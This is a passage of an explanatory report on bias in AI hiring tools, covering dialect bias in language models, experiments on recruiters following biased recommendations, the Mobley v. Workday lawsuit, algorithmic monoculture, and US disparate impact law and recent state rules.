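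All 19 models were more likely to call the Black-named person hireable when the name changed, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But they were all less likely to call the speaker of African American English hireable when the dialect changed, by an average of 30.5 points, a difference that was statistically significant in 14 of them. An employer who tested any of these models only with names could conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants.

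Even in the name experiment, the results were not favourable on every question. Eighteen of the 19 models were less likely to describe a Black-named person as self-disciplined, and the average gap across all the models was six points. Törnberg suspects that developers have concentrated on name bias in hiring because it is visible and easy to test.

The training data may be part of the explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tended to give lower scores to text in African American English. This could teach the language model to avoid the dialect.

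Comparing applicants directly may make the dialect penalty worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate matched tweets in two dialects on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model saw both versions together. Extra training to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits, but less consistently in side-by-side comparisons. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study of names, by contrast, ranking candidates together revealed no reliable racial penalty.

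It is unclear how much dialect bias affects hiring. Törnberg tested hireability with only 15 constructed self-introductions, Hofmann and colleagues used tweets, and neither study tested a model on real applications. Many people who speak African American English write formal applications in standard English, so a model that reads only their résumés might have little dialect to react to. The risk is probably greater when a model assesses a chat interview, a transcript of speech or an applicant's social media posts.

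### Do recruiters follow biased advice?

Most employers keep a person involved. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That review protects applicants only if reviewers notice the software's bias and correct it.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each job, participants saw five résumés. Two belonged to white men and two to equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed who was paying attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other.

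They made their first choice without advice, then saw recommendations that the researchers had programmed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Chance that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
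| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the bias in the recommendations almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only a little when it was severe. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

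This is strong evidence that biased advice can create a gap that would not exist if people chose alone. However, the four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice had no obvious downside. A recruiter might be less likely to follow the software if it recommended someone clearly worse. The participants were also not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake in the choice.

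Professionals may have less time to notice a problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, compared with almost a minute in the experiment. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, said that real hiring data were almost impossible to get (University of Washington, 2025).

The moderate bias in the experiment came from the three embedding models that had favoured white names in 2024, and does not represent the newer chat models in the name audits. The experiment suggests that if an employer used a model that treats names equally, people who followed its advice would make roughly balanced choices. But their willingness to follow advice would be harmful if the model penalised an applicant's dialect.

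The Danish recruiters whom Kaya and Bogers studied deferred less to the algorithm. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. The ratio would have been 0.70 if recruiters had contacted only the algorithm's top recommendations, but it was 0.79 among the recommended candidates they actually contacted. It was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the recommendations, and 0.85 overall for those who looked at them before searching for more candidates.

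The ratio compares all the men and women whose CVs were available, whatever their qualifications, so some of the gap could arise because they were suited to different jobs. Still, the recruiters did not simply copy the algorithm. Unlike the participants in the American experiment, they could not see candidates' names, and they could search for other people if they disliked the list.

Jobindex, their employer, began hiding names and photographs only in September 2021. It introduced the algorithm in 2023 and did not retrain it before the study ended in July 2025. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned to favour men from the period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, it was still repeating the earlier recruiters' bias nearly four years after the company tried to remove the cause.

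## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of hiring software

Many employers buy their hiring software from another company, so an applicant who thinks the software treated them unfairly may not know whom to sue. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the developer, Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. His case is a closely watched test of whether American discrimination law covers companies that make hiring tools for employers. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

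### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected for every one. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no human had read his application.

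He claims that the software learns from biased data, including data on employers' existing staff, and so favours people who resemble those staff. His résumé named Morehouse and gave his graduation year as 1995, details a program could use as proxies for his race and age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on them.

Workday denies all this. A spokesperson told HR Dive, a trade publication, that customers keep full control of hiring and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". But a job qualification, such as a college degree, can also be a proxy for race.

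The main tool in the early part of the case was Candidate Skills Match. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday gained two more tools when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants.

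### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not show why the law covered Workday. Mobley filed a more detailed one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, argued in a brief that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). On 12 July 2024, Lin let the central claims go ahead.

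Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the laws apply to employers. But Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, and found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. His complaint quoted Workday's website, where the company offered to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

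One of her precedents was a 1982 pension case. An outside administrator had calculated retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

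Workday also relied on an appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination. Lin replied that the decision protected supervisors because they had limited resources and because their employers were already liable and closely controlled them. Neither reason applied to Workday. But she rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency. Workday screened applicants but did not find them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

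Her ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the program only applies the employer's rule and takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, used machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others.

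Candidate Skills Match does more than a spreadsheet but less than a system that rejects applicants automatically. The employer writes the job posting and can ignore the label, but Workday's software works out which skills match. In her 2025 order, Lin said that a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, so giving an applicant a "low" label might count as taking part.

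### A vendor with a secret rule

At a hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor intends this, but the employers who use the tool don't know about it. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the rule to be liable for intentional discrimination. The employers would therefore not be liable for it, and if Workday was right that the law did not cover vendors, the vendor would not be liable either, even though it had discriminated on purpose.

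Lin said agent liability is meant to fill this gap. If vendors can be agents, the rejected graduates can sue the only company that knew about the rule.

Without agent liability, applicants could still bring disparate impact claims against the employers, since those claims do not require intent. But such a claim could be very hard to prove against one employer at a time. Suppose 100 employers use the tool, and each normally rejects 70% of applicants at the first screen. Each gets five applicants from historically Black colleges, and the tool rejects all five. At any one employer, this would happen by chance about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it would hardly look suspicious. Across all 100 employers, the tool has rejected all 500 such applicants, which could not plausibly be chance. A claim against the vendor can cover all these rejections in one case.

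The vendor in the hypothetical discriminated deliberately, but a program could learn the same rule from an employer's past rejections, as Barocas and Selbst warned in 2015. Neither the vendor nor the employer would then intend to discriminate, so the applicants would have to rely on a disparate impact claim.

### Why only the disparate impact claims survived

A disparate impact claim requires a significant disparity, a specific employment practice, and evidence that the practice caused the disparity. At this early stage, Mobley needed only to make each plausible. The practice was the use of Workday's screening tools. For the disparity, Judge Lin relied mainly on Mobley's failure to get any of the more than 100 jobs he applied for, and on his claims about biased training data and personality tests. The overnight rejections and published research on biased algorithms, including Amazon's abandoned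 hiring program, supported causation.

Lin described Workday as the "common denominator" of the rejections. She compared them to a single employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants who were all Black, over 40 and suffering from anxiety and depression. The comparison makes Mobley's evidence seem stronger than it is. Those applicants would have different résumés, so their shared traits would be an obvious explanation for the rejections. Mobley's applications presumably all described the same career, so many of his rejections could have been due to something else in it that put employers off.

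Long runs of rejection are also fairly common. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If the chance were 3%, about one in 20 would get none. Many people must therefore have records like Mobley's without having faced discrimination. His record was a reasonable basis for letting the case continue, but it is weak evidence that the tools are biased.

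Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly detect Mobley's race and age from his college and graduation year. Mobley also argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under appeals court precedent, knowing about such effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley can ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent.

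### From one applicant to 15,000

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley, each of whom had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost as many rejections. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which let the plaintiffs notify other applicants and invite them to join. The action covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday after late September 2020 and whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

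Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone, that employers could switch its AI features off, and that applicants' qualifications varied too much for a joint case. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, so hundreds of millions of people might try to join. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave people uninformed. She also ruled that applicants did not have to show they would have got the job, because the injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for damages.

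This decision was preliminary, with a low standard of proof. Later rulings extended the case without deciding whether the tools were biased. In July 2025 Lin included applicants assessed by HiredScore's features in the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate impact claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. This private lawsuit has continued even though the federal government has turned against disparate impact claims.

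On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that any of Workday's customers broke the law. In 2024 Lin had dismissed a different California claim, that Workday had helped employers discriminate, partly because Mobley had not identified an employer that had discriminated.

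### Who has the evidence

To show that the tools are biased, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, what score each person got and what the employer then did. Their lawyers were slow to seek this information. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded records from any of them by January.

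On 29 May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests secret. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Merely telling the public that it tests for bias does not waive Workday's privilege. The article, written for employers, advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. If many companies follow this advice, outsiders will learn less about how well hiring tools work.

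Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants and so did not have to hand it over, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers.

Rerunning an application with one detail changed, as Collier did at St George's, requires access to the software. Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get data, and the judges have denied them some of it.

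### Workday's case against a group trial

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants claiming race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

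Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also said that the three challenged features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, the plaintiffs may be wrong to treat the features as a single system. The labels may also influence some employers more than others, as the contrast between the American hiring experiment and the Danish recruiters suggests.

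Workday also said there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. This may be partly because the plaintiffs could not get the records. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. But the plaintiffs have to prove their claims even if records are missing. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

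Perhaps Workday's most damaging argument is that applicants reported the same outcomes, a rejection or no reply, whether or not the employer had enabled one of the challenged features. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements, only 112 had enabled one, and nearly 500 had not. If older applicants do just as badly when the AI is off, the AI is probably not the cause. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will naturally describe rejections, so these statements do not show how often each group of employers turned people down.

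A better test would compare employers' interview rates before and after they enabled a feature. Suppose that without it, they interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones. If the rates change to 10% and 6%, while other employers' rates stay the same, the feature has probably widened the gap. If they remain at 10% and 8%, the feature has preserved the existing gap. As far as published accounts show, nobody has presented such a comparison in this case.

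Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims, but the trial would be far smaller.

### When many employers use the same screen

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. The term comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole field if all the plants are alike. In hiring, a person whom the algorithm misjudges could be rejected by every employer that uses it.

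Suppose a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer's screen wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the screens make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the employers all use the same screen, and it always gives the same person the same answer, all ten reject 300,000 of the million.

An intermediate case is closer to Workday's description of its business. Suppose the software labels 30% of these people "low", and each employer makes its own decisions but rejects 80% of those with the label. To keep its overall rejection rate at 30%, each employer rejects about 9% of the others.

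| How the ten employers decide | Average number of wrongful rejections per person | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent screens | 3 | 6 |
| Own decisions, influenced by a shared label | 3 | 32,000 |
| One shared screen | 3 | 300,000 |

The average applicant receives three wrongful rejections in every case, so an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in each case. Human discretion keeps most people with a "low" label from being shut out, but a shared label still shuts out thousands of times as many people as independent screens do.

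Monoculture can also widen inequality between groups even if the shared screen is no more biased than the ones it replaced. Suppose every screen wrongly rejects 36% of qualified applicants from group B and 24% from group A. If ten employers use independent screens, all ten reject fewer than 40 in a million qualified applicants from either group. If the employers share one screen, all ten reject 36% of qualified applicants from group B and 24% from group A. The gap at each employer is still 12 points, but the gap in the share rejected everywhere grows from almost zero to 12 points.

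Rishi Bommasani and four co-authors studied this problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divided the number of people whom every system fails by the number expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, this ratio is 1 for independent screens and about 50,000 for a shared one. In experiments on standard data sets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed when systems shared an underlying model but developers adapted it separately. On this evidence, Workday's point about different training data matters, because three tools trained separately should leave fewer people rejected by every employer than one tool would.

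Monoculture can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms may make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. For example, suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters would spot this person half the time, independently of the other firm's, and a program would do so 70% of the time. If both firms rely on recruiters, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75% of the time. If both use the program, this falls to 70%, because when the program misses the applicant, both firms do.

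Each firm would still choose the program. If its rival uses recruiters, switching to the program raises its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 37.5% to 52.5%. If its rival uses the program, switching raises the chance from 32.5% to 35%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of 37.5%.

A comparison with independent screens is generous to human recruiters, who often share the same prejudices. An applicant with a distinctively Black name may face discrimination from many employers that have never bought hiring software. Candidate Skills Match also compares each application with a particular job posting, so the same person could be a "low" match for one job and a "strong" match for another. The number of people whom Workday's tools exclude everywhere could be anywhere from negligible to very large, and measuring it would require applicants' scores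 from many employers.

A shared developer can also correct a mistake for many customers at once, whereas employers with biased recruiters would each have to find and fix the problem themselves.

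## Laws that require intent and laws that do not

Mobley's surviving claims against Workday depend on disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court first recognised in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

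In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court ruled that these statistics were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. It also required workers to disprove the employer's justification. Congress reversed the second requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made employers prove their justification.

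### The disparate impact test

A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

The statute does not set a minimum size for the disparity. In 1978, four federal agencies published a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this *four-fifths rule*, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The table applies the rule to the employer with the postcode model, who has 100 equally able applicants from each group and 50 jobs.

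| How the 50 jobs go out | Hiring rate for A | Hiring rate for B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past managers | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Highest score first | 45% | 5% | 0.11 |
| In proportion to score | 28.2% | 21.8% | 0.77 |
| Lottery | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

Only the lottery passes the ratio test. But the ratio ignores the number of applicants, so courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Drawing 50 names from a hat would produce a gap at least as large as the managers' about one time in seven, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap of 45 to 5.

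A serious disparity can pass the four-fifths rule when there are many applicants. Suppose 100,000 people from each group apply, and a program selects 10% of group A and 8.5% of group B for interview. The ratio of the two rates is 0.85, which passes. But if the program had selected group B at group A's rate, 1,500 more of its members would have been interviewed, and a gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance.

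The worker must also connect the disparity to a particular practice. This could be difficult with a model that combines hundreds of inputs, but the 1991 Act allows a worker to challenge the whole decision-making process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

The postcode employer would struggle to show business necessity. Its model predicts whom the old managers would have hired, and the applicants are equally able. A model trained on a real measure of job performance would be easier to defend. Barocas and Selbst warned in 2016 that this defence could protect many data-mining systems, because they are designed to find correlations with future performance, even when past prejudice helped produce those correlations.

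Training an algorithm to predict a different outcome can be a less discriminatory alternative. The hospital algorithm is an example, although Title VII does not cover patient care. When trained to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs, it selected more Black patients and was better suited to preventing emergencies. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have had little reason to refuse the change.

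The 1991 Act limits how employers can fix a disparity. It forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, so they cannot use the kind of separate cut-offs in hiring that Chouldechova considered for COMPAS.

### Claims that require intent

The US Constitution prohibits racial discrimination by governments only when it is intentional. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed much more often than white applicants. The Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional just because it burdens one race more than another.

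The Supreme Court held in 1979 that to prove intentional discrimination under the Constitution, a challenger must show that officials chose a policy at least partly *because of* its harmful effect on a group. A county would therefore not violate the Constitution merely by continuing to use COMPAS after reading ProPublica's investigation. A disparity can still be evidence of intent, especially when the official explanation for the policy is weak.

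A rule that uses race openly usually counts as intentional discrimination, even if its author meant well. A law that requires intent would therefore cover the program at St George's but not the hospital's cost algorithm, which did not use race. Such a law can also prohibit systems that narrow a racial gap. In Kleinberg and colleagues' admissions simulation, the model that considered race admitted many more Black students, but an American college probably could not use it since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision.

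Title VI of the same 1964 Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including most police departments, hospitals and universities. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin, but federal agencies added regulations against disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. After that ruling, a patient or student with a disparate impact complaint under Title VI had to rely on the government to act, while a job applicant could still sue under Title VII.

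### The federal government's retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to make enforcement a low priority, review pending cases and reconsider existing court orders based on the doctrine. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift protections that people have already won.

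The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints under Title VII, followed with a memo on 15 September. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the EEOC told staff in the memo to close, by the end of the month, nearly all complaints based solely on disparate impact. Workers would receive letters allowing them to sue within 90 days.

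One of them was Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained in 2023 that Amazon's quotas left drivers little or no time to use a bathroom, which she said harmed women more. According to National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025), the EEOC interviewed her in January 2025 and dropped her case in September. She sued the agency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* reports that a judge dismissed the suit in November because closing the investigation had not caused her an injury that a court could recognise. She could still sue Amazon.

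In December 2025 the Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* deleted the department's rules against disparate impact for organisations it funds, which include many police departments. People affected by biased policing software already could not enforce those rules themselves, and now the department cannot enforce them either. Hospitals and universities receive most of their federal money from other departments, but the executive order also required the Attorney General to start removing disparate impact from those departments' Title VI regulations.

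The EEOC adopted a new enforcement plan on 4 June 2026. The previous plan had made AI and automated hiring tools a priority, while the new one rules out any disparate impact litigation by the agency (Mayer Brown, *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities*, 2026). Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases, according to the National Law Review.

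### The argument that disparate impact is unconstitutional

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. It began from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to keep results even across groups.

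Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law was compatible with the Constitution.

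The Office proposed to avoid this conflict by treating a disparity only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. Its model was *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act this way. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reads the opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs* as well. The table compares the established test with the Office's version.

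| Part of the test | Established test | Office of Legal Counsel's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker shows that a specific practice causes the disparity | The same, with strict proof and enough facts to make the link plausible from the start |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and common requirements are presumed job-related |
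| Alternative | Gives the worker another way to win if the employer proves necessity | Required before any employer can be liable, and must be as effective and no more costly |

The changes could make biased software much easier to defend. An employer that ranked applicants by postcode might say that people who live nearby are more likely to arrive on time. Under the established test, the employer would need evidence that this was true and mattered for the job, but a plausible explanation might be enough under the Office's version.

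Under the cost condition, an employer that judges applicants by the reputation of their universities could refuse to collect better information about their skills because it would cost more.

The Office also said that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could deter employers from correcting their software. Evolv dropped commuting distance from its model because distance can correlate with race. If a company did that today to help one group, a member of another group might sue. The Office did not discuss such a case in its opinion, and the company could reply that it was removing an unfair factor rather than aiming for a particular balance.

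### The replies

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They noted that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not seem to require intent. They also objected that the Office had produced no evidence that the established test pressures employers to make decisions by race.

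*Ricci* shows that such pressure can exist, but one case does not show how common it is. Employers can also respond to a disparity by validating a test, choosing a better label or dropping an irrelevant input, none of which requires sorting people by race. The Office's concern is strongest when an employer has no better way to select people and adjusts its choices until it passes the four-fifths rule.

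The Office had a reasonable point about the facts of *Griggs*. Duke Power had strictly segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so the company may well have intended to discriminate. But the Supreme Court did not rely on that suspicion. It wrote that the "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" practices that work as barriers.

Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, argued in *The assault on civil rights* (2026) that *Callais* does not apply to employment. He pointed out that earlier decisions restricted governments' use of race in drawing electoral districts, but that the Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. He also said that nothing in the law requires workers to offer an alternative to the employer's practice. That is right if the employer cannot show business necessity, because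 the worker then wins without offering one. If the employer does show it, the 1991 Act requires the worker to identify an alternative.

The opinion is therefore weak as an account of existing law, although the current Supreme Court might accept some of its arguments. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect these arguments in future cases.

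### What remains in force

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) notes that in March a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of a different statute. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that employers may still need to collect data on race and sex under some state laws, although the EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to report it.

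Mobley's age claim is also safer than his race claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address age discrimination law, because the Constitution restricts distinctions by age much less than distinctions by race.

But workers have lost a publicly funded investigator that could demand evidence from employers. Even Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get data, and most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer. The EEOC has also cut many of the statisticians and labour economists it would need to build a case about hiring software, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

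Some of the guidance behind the test may be withdrawn too. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes a lawyer who said in June that the Uniform Guidelines remained in force and that courts still cited them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has since gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would leave the four-fifths rule without federal backing, but it would not change Title VII.

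In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). People in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods are more likely to have records, so an employer that rejects applicants with records will turn away more of them, even if they behave no differently from anyone else. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that criminal background checks are job-related.

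### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI law was meant to make companies prevent discrimination before anyone had to sue. It required developers of AI systems and the companies that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This included unlawful differences in impact, whether or not anyone intended them. The law covered important decisions in areas such as hiring, education, health care, housing and lending, but not policing or sentencing.

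Under the law, a developer had to give its customers information about the system's training data, limitations and risks of discrimination. A deployer had to manage those risks, assess the system's impact regularly and tell people when it was using the system to make an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer had to give reasons and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

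Colorado first postponed the law from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May 2026 the state replaced the duty of care with a law that requires notice, explanation and human review.

The difference would matter to the postcode employer's applicants. Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to look for foreseeable discrimination, and a simple count would have revealed the gap of 45 to 5. With notice and an explanation, a rejected southerner could learn that postcode had counted against them. Mobley never learned that much. But an explanation given to one applicant does not show how the system treats a whole group.

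Human review may not correct the gap either, since people in the American hiring experiment mostly followed biased recommendations. A reviewer who considers an appeal with new information may be more independent, but someone has to appeal first. But explanation and review can help anyone the software misjudges, including people whose group does well on average. These requirements are also easier for a company to follow than a general duty of reasonable care.

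### Other state, city and European rules

Other governments have made different choices about intent, and most of their rules cover only some of the four sectors.

| Rule | Main requirement | Sectors it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law, from January 2026 | Do not develop or deploy AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Not limited to one sector |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment, from January 2026 | Do not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and notify workers | Hiring |
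| California civil rights regulations, from October 2025 | Avoid unjustified disparate impact, and keep records for four years | Hiring |
| California privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Offer notice, an explanation and, in many cases, an opt-out or appeal | Hiring, health and admissions, mainly at larger businesses |
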